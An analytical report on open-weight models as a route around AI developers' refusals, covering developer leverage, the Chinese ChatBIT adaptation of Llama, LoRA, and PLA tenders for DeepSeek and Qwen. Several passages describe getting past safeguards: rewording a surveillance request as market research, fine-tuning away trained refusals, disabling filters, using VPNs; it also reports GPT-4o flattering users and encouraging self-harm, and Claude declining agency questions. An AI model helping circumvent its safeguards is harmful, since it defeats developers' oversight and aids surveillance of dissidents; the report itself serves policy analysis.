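# Self-hosted open-weight AI models as a way around developers' refusal

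## What AI developers can refuse, and what a download changes

Anyone can download an open-weight AI model and run it on their own computers. Some of the companies that build large language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, release them this way. Others keep their models on their own machines and sell access over the internet, so they can turn a government away, forbid it certain uses, or cut it off. A government that self-hosts a model, meaning that it downloads the model and runs it on machines it controls, escapes some of these refusals. Researchers in China's armed forces have adapted both American and Chinese models, and other militaries use open-weight models too. How much power the developer keeps over such users depends on exactly what they get when they download a model.

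### What a download contains

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The numbers that set these strengths are the model's weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research by more than 100 experts, describes how developers produce the weights. They run an enormous number of examples through the network, and when the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights. The first stage of training, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Pre-training produces a general model that developers have not yet adapted for any particular use.

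Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data to suit it to a task. A hospital, for example, might fine-tune a model on a large collection of radiological images. At this stage developers also reward the outputs they want and penalise those they don't, which can teach a model to decline certain requests. This trained refusal is stored in the weights, along with everything else the model has learned. Distillation is a cheaper way to produce a capable model, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples, although a stronger model must already exist to learn from.

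Running a trained model to get answers is called inference. It uses the weights without changing them, and anyone who has the weights and enough chips can do it.

Most people, however, use more than a set of weights. ChatGPT, for example, combines OpenAI's models with a chat interface, web access and software that checks content. Filters that block harmful questions or answers are often part of the software around a model, so a person who downloads only the weights does not get those filters.

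Developers can give people different degrees of access to a model. They may keep it to themselves, let people use it through an app, or let customers' software send requests to it through a programming interface (an API). Some let customers fine-tune a model that stays on the developer's machines. All of these models are closed, because the developer keeps the weights and people can use the model only on terms the developer has agreed to. Developers of open-weight models let people download the weights, with or without conditions of use. Most of these developers withhold the training data and code, and some, like Meta with its Llama models, attach restrictive licences, though people often call such models "open source".

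### The developer's levers

A developer has leverage over a use it objects to if it can prevent that use, limit it or make it costly. The most direct way is to refuse the customer. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The figure is the company's own, but it gives an idea of how much revenue a refusal can cost a developer.

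A developer can also accept a customer and set terms of use. OpenAI's policies forbid using its AI for "communications surveillance, or unauthorized monitoring of individuals", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025). Terms do little by themselves if nobody can detect a breach. RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025) describes how researchers affiliated with China's People's Liberation Army built a military model, ChatBIT, on Meta's Llama, even though Meta's policy ruled out military applications.

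A model trained to refuse a request declines it without anyone having to watch for a breach. These refusals can cause problems even for a government that the developer has agreed to serve. In a court case over Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon supply chains, the US government produced evidence that Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

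While a developer runs a model on its own machines, it can monitor use with automatic classifiers that flag suspicious requests and investigators who follow them up. It can cut off access by closing one account or withdrawing the model from everyone. It can also change a model that people are already using. After OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model in April 2025, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version.

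A developer can also withhold two things a customer will want later: its engineers' help and the next version of the model. The engineers' help matters when the customer's task is unusual. The Pentagon would probably need Anthropic's engineers to customise Claude for military work, according to a Reuters report summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic still won't give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its AI models* (2026). Without the next version, the customer is left with a model that rival models will overtake.

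A developer can combine several controls in one contract. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a deal with the Pentagon that prohibits using its models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. OpenAI says it will supply the models only through the cloud, run and update its own classifiers, withhold versions without safety training, and keep its own security-cleared staff involved. It also says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. This is the company's own account, and the agreement also allows "all lawful purposes", so it is better evidence of which controls a developer wants to keep than of how well they would work against a determined customer.

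### A ministry asks for a surveillance tool

An interior ministry might want a tool to flag dissidents' posts on social media. If its technicians try a closed model first, they need an account. The developer can refuse to serve the ministry or the whole country, though the technicians may get around this by using a private contractor or a VPN (software that disguises where a user is connecting from). To sign up, they must accept terms that forbid surveillance. The model may then refuse to plan the tool or write its code, but it may comply if they describe the job as market research.

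The developer has the best chance of stopping the tool once it is running. Every post that the ministry wants sorted goes to the developer's servers with an instruction to pick out critics of the government, so the developer can notice the pattern and close the account. The tool then stops working until the ministry finds another model. The developer can also decline to send engineers if the ministry asks for help improving the tool's results in a minority language, and decline to sell the ministry a better model when one comes out.

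OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes banning two similar users. One wanted promotional materials and project plans for a "probe" that would scan X, Facebook, TikTok and other platforms for political, ethnic and religious content, purportedly for a government client. The other, probably connected to a Chinese government entity, wanted a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records to give early warning of travel by Uyghurs whom the authorities class as high-risk. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) covers a group of accounts, probably from China and connecting through VPNs, that also sought help designing social media monitoring systems.

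These bans are weaker evidence of control than they may seem. The first two users asked ChatGPT for plans and paperwork, and did not use it to do any monitoring. OpenAI could not establish whether any Chinese government body had ever used either tool. It could close the accounts, but it could not stop work done elsewhere, and a government with access to another model could continue. A comparison with downloaded models should start from this imperfect control, which users can evade and which covers only the part of a project that passes through the developer's servers.

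Suppose the ministry downloads an open-weight model instead. It does not have to apply to the developer, whose only decision was to publish the weights for everyone. A website that hosts the files, such as Hugging Face, can take them down, and Bengio and colleagues regard this as a significant barrier for casual users. But a ministry can look for a copy saved or posted elsewhere. The licence may prohibit surveillance, but the developer may never find out that the ministry has broken it.

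The model may still decline when the technicians ask for a plan and some code, because its trained refusals came with the weights. This is the only point in their daily work where the developer's wishes may get in their way. They can reword the request or fine-tune the model until it complies. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at most hope to make the job onerous. If the developer has published filters alongside the weights, the technicians can leave them switched off.

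After that the tool runs in the ministry's own building, and the developer sees none of the posts. This privacy is one good reason to publish weights, since it lets a hospital use a self-hosted model without sending patients' records to another company, but it protects the ministry just as well. The developer has no account to close and cannot impose a correction. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI could reverse the GPT-4o update, but has no reliable way to stop people using and sharing the copies they already have of gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

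The ministry still needs people to sell or rent it chips, and people able and willing to set the model up and adapt it, and any of them can refuse. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, point out that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune. They therefore expect the danger of deliberate misuse at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors. A national ministry may well be one, but a town police department probably is not, at least for the largest models.

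The ministry's copy will keep working as it did on the day of the download, but the ministry will get the developer's later improvements only if the developer publishes those too.

### Build-time and run-time leverage

A developer has build-time leverage before release, when it decides what to train a model to do and whether to release it. It has run-time leverage during use, when it can monitor, change or cut off access. Trained refusals clearly belong to build time, and account bans to run time. Terms of use are harder to classify, because a developer writes them before release but can enforce them only if it learns of a breach, which for a closed model it does largely through monitoring. Withholding the next version is a build-time decision about a new model, though it puts pressure on people using the old one.

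*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for restricting access to the most capable systems, lists what the developer of a hosted model can do: monitor usage, limit how many requests a user sends, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The paper argues that once someone downloads a model, the developer loses each of these powers "with respect to that copy". The developer can still police the version it hosts itself and keep its next model closed. Tse and colleagues describe release as one-directional, since a developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot close one whose weights it has published. Theft would have much the same effect as publication, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights as of December 2025.

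When a government installs a closed model on its own network under contract, the developer may be no more able to monitor it than if the government had downloaded open weights. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic told an American court it has no visibility into Claude and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon has deployed it. But the developer of a closed model has chosen its customer, agreed terms with it and can refuse it the next version, whereas a developer that publishes weights has given anyone who wants them the means to run and change the model.

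A download ends run-time leverage over the downloaded copy. Any remaining restraint on the ministry must come from the weights themselves, the inputs it needs to use them, or future releases. Developers decide what goes into the weights and whether to publish again, but they have much less say over the inputs. They can refuse to send their own engineers, but the ministry can hire others, and its supply of chips depends on manufacturers, cloud companies and the governments that control exports. A chip shortage could therefore stop the ministry's project without giving the developer any leverage over it.

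## How Chinese military researchers adapted Llama

ChatBIT is a military chatbot for intelligence work that Chinese researchers built on Llama, against Meta's terms. Its six authors published a paper on it in June 2024. The case drew wide attention on 1 November 2024, when Reuters published *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) and the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, published a longer study, *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024). Later coverage repeated several details from these two accounts that are wrong or doubtful, and the abstract of the original paper helps to correct them.

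### The team, the data and the base model

The abstract is from *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024). Four of the six authors, including the first-named, worked at universities, three at the Beijing Institute of Technology (BIT) and one at Minzu University. The other two, Geng Guotong and Li Weiwei, worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body. Their grant came from Beijing's natural science foundation. Cheung credits ChatBIT to researchers from the Academy, but the affiliations and funding fit a university project with military partners at least as well as a PLA programme.

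Open-source intelligence is intelligence that analysts draw from public material, such as news reports and websites. Zhang and colleagues wanted a language model to help with this work, but found that existing models made up information too often for analysts to rely on them. They collected about 100,000 dialogue records on military subjects from the internet and used them to fine-tune LLaMA-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, which are essentially its weights.

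The authors intended ChatBIT for intelligence analysis and said they would later explore strategic planning, simulation training and command decision-making. Pomfret and Pang reported that the authors did not say whether anyone had put it into service. China's defence ministry, the institutions and the researchers did not reply to Reuters' questions.

Accounts differ on which Llama model the team used. Meta released Llama 1 in February 2023 and Llama 2 in July 2023, both with a 13-billion-parameter version. Pomfret and Pang name Llama 2 but give its release date as February 2023, which is Llama 1's. The Japan Times printed the Reuters story with the wording "an earlier Llama 2 13B" model, while Pakistan Today printed it with "an earlier Llama 13B". In July 2025, RSIS still named Llama 2 as the base model.

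Cheung also names Llama 2, but he describes a model that Meta introduced in early 2023 and trained on one trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Those details belong to Llama 1. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reports one trillion training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model, while *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports two trillion for its successor. The ChatBIT abstract uses the name "LLaMA-13B", which Meta's researchers also used for the Llama 1 model. The base was therefore probably Llama 1, although the name alone is not proof.

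Llama 1 was an awkward choice for a Chinese team. Two-thirds of its training data came from a web crawl from which Meta had removed non-English pages, and Meta included Wikipedia articles only in 20 languages that use the Latin or Cyrillic alphabet. Cheung reports that Chinese researchers complained about Llama's shortage of Chinese text and lack of military material. These gaps gave them a reason to prefer Chinese models once good ones were available, and the PLA later turned to DeepSeek and Qwen.

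### Low-rank adaptation

According to Cheung, the ChatBIT team used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little computing power. The abstract mentions only fine-tuning in general, so Cheung is the only source for this detail.

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in a model. The training software also stores running averages for each weight to guide the next adjustment, so training a model takes far more memory than running it. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small correction to them.

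A model's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. A matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns turns a list of k numbers, x, into a list of d numbers, h. LoRA adds a correction to this output, using two thin matrices, B and A:

h = W₀x + BAx

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Engineers choose a small value for r, which is called the rank. The product BA has the same shape as W₀ but takes only r × (d + k) numbers to specify, instead of d × k. B starts as all zeros, so before training the adapted model behaves exactly like the original. Training then changes only B and A. Afterward, engineers can permanently add BA to W₀, and the model runs as fast as it did before.

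The 13-billion-parameter Llama 1 shows how much this saves. The model has 40 layers, each with square matrices of 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns that help it relate the words of a text to one another. One such matrix holds 5,120 × 5,120 = 26,214,400 weights. With a rank of 8, which *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses as its example, LoRA instead trains 8 × (5,120 + 5,120) = 81,920 numbers, or one for every 320 weights in the matrix.

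In their largest test, Hu and colleagues adapted two of these matrices in each layer. Doing the same in Llama 1 would mean adapting 80 matrices by training 6,553,600 numbers, equal to about 0.05% of the model's 13 billion. At two bytes per number, the correction would take up about 13 megabytes and the whole model 26 gigabytes. The ChatBIT team may have chosen a different rank or adapted more matrices, but the trained share would still have been small at any usual setting.

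LoRA reduces the memory needed for training by a smaller factor, because the computer still has to load all the original weights. When Hu and colleagues adapted GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, the file of trained weights shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, but training memory fell only from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. Across four families of models, LoRA performed about as well as full fine-tuning or better.

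Hu and colleagues published their code, and Chinese security researchers were following work of this kind. In 2024, Gao, Shen and colleagues at the engineering university of the People's Armed Police, a Chinese paramilitary force, surveyed ways to fine-tune language models for military tasks (*Review of Military Applications of Foundation Model Technology*).

A similar project gives a rough idea of what ChatBIT may have cost. In March 2023, LMSYS, a group of researchers mostly from American universities, fine-tuned the same size of Llama 1 to make a chatbot called Vicuna-13B. *Vicuna* (2023) reports training on about 70,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT. This took eight chips one day and cost around $300. That is 192 chip-hours, while LMSYS puts the model's original training, which Meta paid for, at 135,000. The ChatBIT team had somewhat more records, which may have been longer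 or shorter, but its training bill was probably small too.

### What the tests measured

Zhang and colleagues compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B on questions about military subjects. They scored the answers with BLEU, used mainly for machine translation, and ROUGE, used mainly for summaries. Both measure how much wording a model's answer shares with a reference answer. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that appears in both answers in the same order.

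ChatBIT scored higher on all four measures, by 2.39 points on BLEU, 3.21 on ROUGE-1, 2.26 on ROUGE-2 and 1.59 on ROUGE-L. These leads are small if the scores are out of 100, as they usually are. The authors concluded that ChatBIT gives more accurate and reliable information than Vicuna.

Shared wording is poor evidence of accuracy. If the reference answer is "The brigade has four battalions", the wrong answer "The brigade has five battalions" matches four of the five words, while the correct answer "It consists of four battalions" matches only two. These scores give the number no more weight than the word "has", although an intelligence analyst would care about the number.

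The comparison with Vicuna also favoured ChatBIT, which had just been trained on military dialogues, while Vicuna had been trained on general conversations. If the test questions resembled those military dialogues, ChatBIT could have scored higher by matching their phrasing, even on subjects where its answers were no more accurate than Vicuna's. The researchers could have made a stronger case by asking analysts to mark the answers for factual errors, since false information was the problem they had set out to solve.

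The researchers did discuss some individual answers. Cheung reports that ChatBIT correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory's work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna answered incorrectly. When the researchers asked about a way to measure a weapon's contribution to combat effectiveness, ChatBIT gave a detailed analysis and Vicuna a superficial one. These examples are more informative than the overlap scores because they concern the answers' content. But the researchers chose them, and a handful of answers cannot show how often ChatBIT makes things up.

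Pomfret and Pang wrote that ChatBIT outperformed models "roughly 90% as capable as" OpenAI's GPT-4, and Tom's Hardware applied the 90% figure to ChatBIT itself. The figure comes from LMSYS's announcement of a different chatbot, Vicuna. LMSYS put 80 questions each to Vicuna, ChatGPT and Google's Bard. GPT-4 served only as the judge, marking each answer out of ten. Vicuna's total was 638, or 92% of ChatGPT's 693. LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and warned that GPT-4 was not very good at judging answers on coding and mathematics.

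A more conventional test suggests a much larger gap. According to Meta's Llama 2 paper, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 1 scored 46.9% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions covering many academic subjects, while the Llama 2 model of the same size scored 54.8% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. The Llama scores are for the unadapted models, but fine-tuning on 100,000 military dialogues was unlikely to close a gap of more than 30 points in general knowledge. Fortune (2024) pointed out that it was unclear what "capable" meant in the Reuters report and whether anyone was using ChatBIT.

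### Jamming, simulated forces and police work

Cheung found several other Chinese projects that used Llama. Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), one of the country's largest defence companies, used Llama 2 in a simulation of air combat in which an aircraft jams enemy radar to defend itself. Llama 2 set the general jamming settings, and a second program, trained by trial and error with a numerical reward for successful moves, made rapid adjustments as the enemy manoeuvred. Adding Llama raised the reward by about 25 to 31%.

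This was a more directly military task than answering questions about public information, and the result is easier to interpret than ChatBIT's overlap scores. But the reward depends on how the researchers modelled the radar and which outcomes they chose to count, so a 25% increase in the simulation does not mean that a real aircraft would be 25% more likely to escape a missile.

Researchers at NORINCO, an arms maker under American sanctions, explored using Llama 2 to control simulated troops and vehicles in military exercises. The model would use information about terrain, enemy movements and threats to determine how the simulated forces should respond, so that soldiers could train against a less predictable opponent. Cheung reproduces the researchers' diagram of a training process for the largest Llama 2 model, which has 70 billion parameters. He says the approach could improve PLA training,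 but gives no measured result.

Researchers in Yueqing, a city in Zhejiang province, studied models based on Llama for police work. The models would extract information from reports, summarise incidents and sort them by type, leaving officers more time for emergencies. The researchers also considered using them on social media posts, surveillance transcripts and crime records. Cheung describes a study in Yueqing and a simulation at AVIC, though under a heading that calls such models "deployed" for policing and electronic warfare.

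These papers show that interest in Llama extended well beyond the ChatBIT team. They are less useful for judging what the PLA or the police were using in operations, because researchers publish experiments that work and have reason to present them favourably, while a military using such a model operationally might keep it secret.

### Meta's response

Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Reuters that any use of Meta's models by the PLA was unauthorised and broke the company's acceptable use policy. In a statement carried by Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, a spokesperson added that the alleged role of a "single, and outdated" American model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars to overtake the United States in AI. In a longer version sent to Gizmodo, Meta also argued that Chinese companies were releasing open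 models at least as fast as American companies. Within days of the reports, Meta announced that it was opening Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors.

It was fair to call the model "outdated". The February 2024 survey *Large Language Models* records that Mistral-7B, a French model, had already beaten the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on every benchmark in the comparison, with about half as many parameters. But LoRA works on newer models too, and in July 2024 Meta had released Llama 3.1, which it said rivalled the best closed models. The word "single" was harder to defend, since AVIC and NORINCO had both used Llama 2, including the 70-billion-parameter version at NORINCO.

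Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, questioned whether the ChatBIT team could have achieved much with only 100,000 dialogue records, which she called "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens used to train most models. The comparison is misleading because training a model from scratch takes trillions of tokens, but the ChatBIT team was fine-tuning a model that Meta had already trained. LMSYS also made Vicuna by fine-tuning, with fewer records. Pineau's doubt is more convincing if it is about knowledge, since 100,000 dialogues can change how a model answers but probably cannot teach it much new information about military affairs.

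William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Reuters that he did not see how anyone could keep China "out of the cookie jar", because leading Chinese and American AI scientists collaborate too closely for China to miss out on new developments. His argument is about knowledge in general, however, and Meta could have kept Llama's weights private.

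The effect of that would have depended on what else the ChatBIT team could have downloaded. When Meta released Llama 1 in early 2023, its researchers knew of several other open models, including China's GLM, but considered none of them competitive with the best closed models. A refusal then would probably have left the ChatBIT team with a worse starting point. But by the time the team published, Mistral-7B was also available, and Meta had no control over it. Meta could have kept the team from using Llama, but acting alone it could probably only have delayed a chatbot of this kind.

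### The refusals that ChatBIT tested

Meta's ban on military use did not stop any of these projects. Cheung calls the restrictions "paper tigers". The ban also doesn't seem to have worried the ChatBIT team, who named Llama in their abstract and listed their military affiliations on the paper. Meta's recorded objection came at least four months later, in reply to reporters.

The case provides much less evidence about trained refusals. Meta's Llama 2 paper distinguishes models that were only pre-trained, such as Llama 1, from products such as ChatGPT that their developers fine-tuned heavily for safety and usefulness. Meta gave its own safety training to Llama 2-Chat, the conversational version of Llama 2. If the ChatBIT team started from Llama 1, as seems likely, the team had no safety training to remove. Even a model with trained refusals would probably have explained what the US Army Research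 Laboratory does, since that information is public and most people would do no harm with it.

It is also uncertain how much keeping Llama closed would have helped Meta stop the team. An analyst's questions about foreign laboratories look much like a student's, and a developer monitoring millions of conversations could easily miss them. Fine-tuning would have been harder to hide, because the team would have had to upload its 100,000 military dialogues to Meta's servers. AVIC's jamming simulation would also have stood out if it had sent repeated requests for ways to disrupt an enemy radar.

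## The Chinese military's move to DeepSeek and Qwen

At least one PLA buyer was already looking for a Chinese model when the ChatBIT story broke in November 2024. In October, it had published a notice asking for GLM, a model family from the Beijing company Zhipu, to run on a military office network where it could be adapted for local use. (Zhipu co-wrote the risk framework with Concordia AI under its other name, Z.ai.) Meta had not yet publicly objected to ChatBIT, so its objection cannot explain this buyer's choice.

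The notice is one of several that two committees of the US House of Representatives described in a joint report on 20 November 2026. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) describes the inquiry as an investigation of American companies that use Chinese open-weight models, but the committees also examined the Chinese military's purchasing records. The details of those records below come from *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), an account of the report by the news agency IANS.

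### From one model to four

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released the weights of R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, in January 2025. Haver (2025), in *Artificial Eyes*, a study for the security company Recorded Future, judged it very likely that the PLA rapidly adopted DeepSeek's models in the following months. She also judged it very likely that the PLA and China's defence industry had built intelligence tools on both Chinese and foreign models, including Meta's and OpenAI's. The change was therefore gradual, and some researchers may have kept using Llama while procurement officers asked for DeepSeek.

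Two of the defence companies that had experimented with Llama 2 also adopted DeepSeek. In February 2025 NORINCO unveiled the P60, a military vehicle that can carry out support missions by itself at 50 kilometres per hour. According to Reuters, it ran on DeepSeek, and Communist Party officials promoted it as an early showcase. The vehicle appeared weeks after R1, so its designers must either have added DeepSeek late or used one of the company's earlier models. A senior AVIC engineer who had worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters said in spring 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek, and praised its potential for aeronautical research.

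For the same story, published in October 2025, Reuters reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. Its reporters saw a dozen tenders issued by PLA bodies that year that pointed to DeepSeek, and only one that mentioned Qwen, Alibaba's model family. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), another Jamestown study, counted dozens of documents naming DeepSeek in six months on the PLA's procurement website. Jamestown had shown Reuters its findings early, but Reuters could not verify all the tenders, so Reuters' smaller count is safer to rely on.

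Either number is tiny compared with the PLA's total purchasing. Cheung and Lau report that the website carries around 25,000 notices a day. That is about 4.5 million in six months, so even 90 notices for DeepSeek would be one in 50,000. But the website shows only what the PLA is willing to publish, and its most sensitive projects are unlikely to be there.

*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) draws on thousands of the PLA's AI-related procurement documents. In one, from August 2025, a unit requested a DeepSeek system to translate, extract key facts from texts, draft documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another request was for a DeepSeek system to command groups of unmanned vehicles, and a third was for a DeepSeek model to use with propaganda and "psychological attack" systems. Most of the August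 request is office work for intelligence staff, similar to what the ChatBIT team intended. Controlling unmanned vehicles is much more demanding, because there is no time for an analyst to catch mistakes.

The 2026 records more often name several models together. In January the military sought servers for an "intelligent command information system" on which developers could work with both Qwen and DeepSeek. In May it requested comments on a project that would use DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi (from the Beijing company Moonshot AI) and models from MiniMax, another Chinese developer, to write software and build AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). In a notice of 2 July, it asked for either DeepSeek or Qwen to help produce medical records, check their quality and assist with clinical decisions.

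All four families in the May project had to work entirely on an internal military network with no internet access. Someone would have to carry the weights in on a disk or through a controlled transfer. Such a network all but requires self-hosting, because a closed model would run there only if its developer agreed to install it. A writer in the PLA's official newspaper warned in August 2024 that large models can draw only on what they learned in training, and so cannot replace fresh intelligence. On an isolated network, staff would have to supply that intelligence themselves.

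The most aggressive item in the committees' list is a notice of 10 July that specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a closed set of computers on which personnel can practise. The model was to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The year is uncertain because IANS doesn't print it, though the notice's place beside records from January 2026 suggests July 2026. But McFaul and Bresnick had already described a cyber range tender with the same two phrases, which a military unit in Anhui province published in March 2025. The PLA may have advertised the project twice, or a second unit may have copied the first one's wording. Or both accounts may describe a single tender, with the wrong date in one of them. In that case, the tender would date from the first rush of interest in DeepSeek and would be weak evidence of what the PLA wanted in 2026.

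### How much the tenders prove

A tender shows what a buyer wants, but not whether a supplier delivered the system or anyone used it. The House committees did not identify a live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek, and Reuters could not establish whether all the products in its documents existed. CSET, the Georgetown centre where McFaul and Bresnick work, found in a broader study of PLA requests for AI that most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months. Those terms fit an experiment, because a command system for a whole army would take far more money and time.

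Cheung and Lau found that companies, most of them private, had won contracts to build DeepSeek tools. These contracts are better evidence than requests. Haver describes a defence contractor that claimed to have supplied the PLA with a DeepSeek model for open-source intelligence, but she warns that companies selling such tools have a reason to exaggerate how well they work.

Researchers may also exaggerate. A team at Xi'an Technological University claimed in May 2025 that its DeepSeek system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this. The figure for humans is hard to believe, because the planners would have to finish a scenario every 17 seconds for two days and nights. The system would have had to assess more than 200 scenarios a second. A large language model could hardly write a separate analysis of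 each that fast, so a conventional simulation probably did most of the calculation.

The studies are also less independent than their number suggests. Reuters, Jamestown, CSET, Recorded Future and the House committees all drew on Chinese military procurement records, so several of their accounts may describe the same tender. Several also argue for policies. McFaul and Bresnick want tighter limits on China's access to American chips. The committees' Republican chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, made 12 recommendations, and Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* lists among them a ban on Chinese models in government systems and federal contract work. Military tenders support the case for that ban, so the chairmen had little reason to emphasize how small or tentative the projects were.

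Still, the general trend is believable. Reuters and Jamestown had reported the PLA's preference for DeepSeek months before the House inquiry began in April 2026, and the same preference appears in patents and in articles by the PLA's own researchers. It is much less certain how many of these projects got beyond a trial.

### Why the buyers wanted Chinese models

The simplest reason for the move is language, because Llama was trained on little Chinese text. A unit that wants a model to draft documents or check medical records needs one that writes good Chinese, and Chinese developers had strong commercial reasons to build one. According to researchers at Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, many Chinese laboratories at first built on Meta's Llama and its design as they scrambled to respond to ChatGPT.

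The new models were also good and cheap. In a foreword published by the House Homeland Security Committee, the chairmen write that American businesses are choosing Chinese open-weight models because they cost little, are easy to customise and compete with leading American systems. Anysphere, the American company behind the Cursor coding tool, built its main model on one of Moonshot's. PLA procurement officers could choose Chinese models for the same reasons, without any political motive.

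PLA researchers make more specific claims about efficiency, some of them weak. According to a paper from the National University of Defense Technology, a military university, training DeepSeek's design takes about 40% less energy than training models of GPT-4's class, with equal accuracy. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's energy use, so the comparison must rest on an estimate. The saving would also go to DeepSeek, which paid for the training, whereas a military unit that downloads the finished weights cares about the cost of inference.

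Experts at the same university see uses in electronic warfare, where a model could combine data from radar, satellites and drones. Others want DeepSeek on board drones and unmanned boats, so that it keeps working when an enemy jams the link to headquarters. The risk of jamming is a strong argument for self-hosting, but it applies equally to any open-weight model small enough to run on board, including Llama.

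Chinese models have a clearer advantage on Chinese chips. A model needs software suited to the processor it runs on, and most AI software was developed around the chips of the American company Nvidia. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites the consultant Paul Triolo as saying that developers including Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend processors. Many PLA tenders require domestic hardware, and the units issuing them benefit from this work without repeating it. Meta had no comparable reason to make Llama run well on Huawei's chips.

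There are also political reasons to choose a domestic model. Chinese officials and military writers speak of "algorithmic sovereignty", meaning depending less on Western technology and keeping control of important digital systems. A military that has a foreign company's weights might still worry about what the company trained into them and whether it will keep publishing new ones. Choosing a domestic developer eases both concerns. It also lets officers present the purchase as a national achievement, which Cheung and Lau think helps DeepSeek's supporters in arguments inside the PLA.

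It is hard to tell how much each motive mattered, because language, price, chips and politics all favoured the same models. In hardware, where sovereignty and performance conflict, the PLA has not always put sovereignty first. In May 2025 one of its laboratories asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips to run its Chinese models, although American export rules bar those chips from China.

### The Llama inside "DeepSeek-70B"

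That laboratory wanted the chips for research on how objects appear to electromagnetic and infrared sensors. It named two models, Qwen-32B and "DeepSeek-70B", which have 32 billion and 70 billion parameters. The second name almost certainly refers to a model that DeepSeek built on Llama.

DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters, too many for most users to run. The paper that introduced it also described six smaller models, which DeepSeek made by distillation. It fine-tuned existing models from other developers, four Qwen and two Llama, on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, so that they learned to reason in a similar way. The one with 70 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, is based on Meta's Llama 3.3. The tender's short name doesn't prove that the laboratory meant this model, but none of DeepSeek's other well-known models is the same size.

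If so, this PLA laboratory was still asking for an American model six months after Meta told Reuters that military use of Llama was unauthorised. Meta did the expensive pre-training, and DeepSeek trained the model further. Meta's licence covers models that others build on Llama, so its ban on military use would still formally apply. The ban had even less chance of working here than with ChatBIT, since the laboratory could get the weights from DeepSeek's page and might not have known that Meta was involved.

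A dozen tenders were for DeepSeek and one was for Qwen, but the PLA probably uses Qwen more than that count suggests. A unit with modest computers that asks for "DeepSeek" may well get one of the six small models, four of which are Qwen models with extra training. The other two are built on Llama, so the break with Llama is probably also less complete than the tenders suggest.

### Doubts inside the PLA

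Some Chinese military institutions strongly support DeepSeek, but even its supporters say the PLA must confirm its claimed advantages in the military's own tests. Researchers at the PLA Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy thought DeepSeek's R1 model was far too large for small autonomous vehicles. They considered DeepSeek's V3 more compact and better suited, but found its reasoning shallower. Cheung and Lau report that V3 sometimes produced unstable or dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively.

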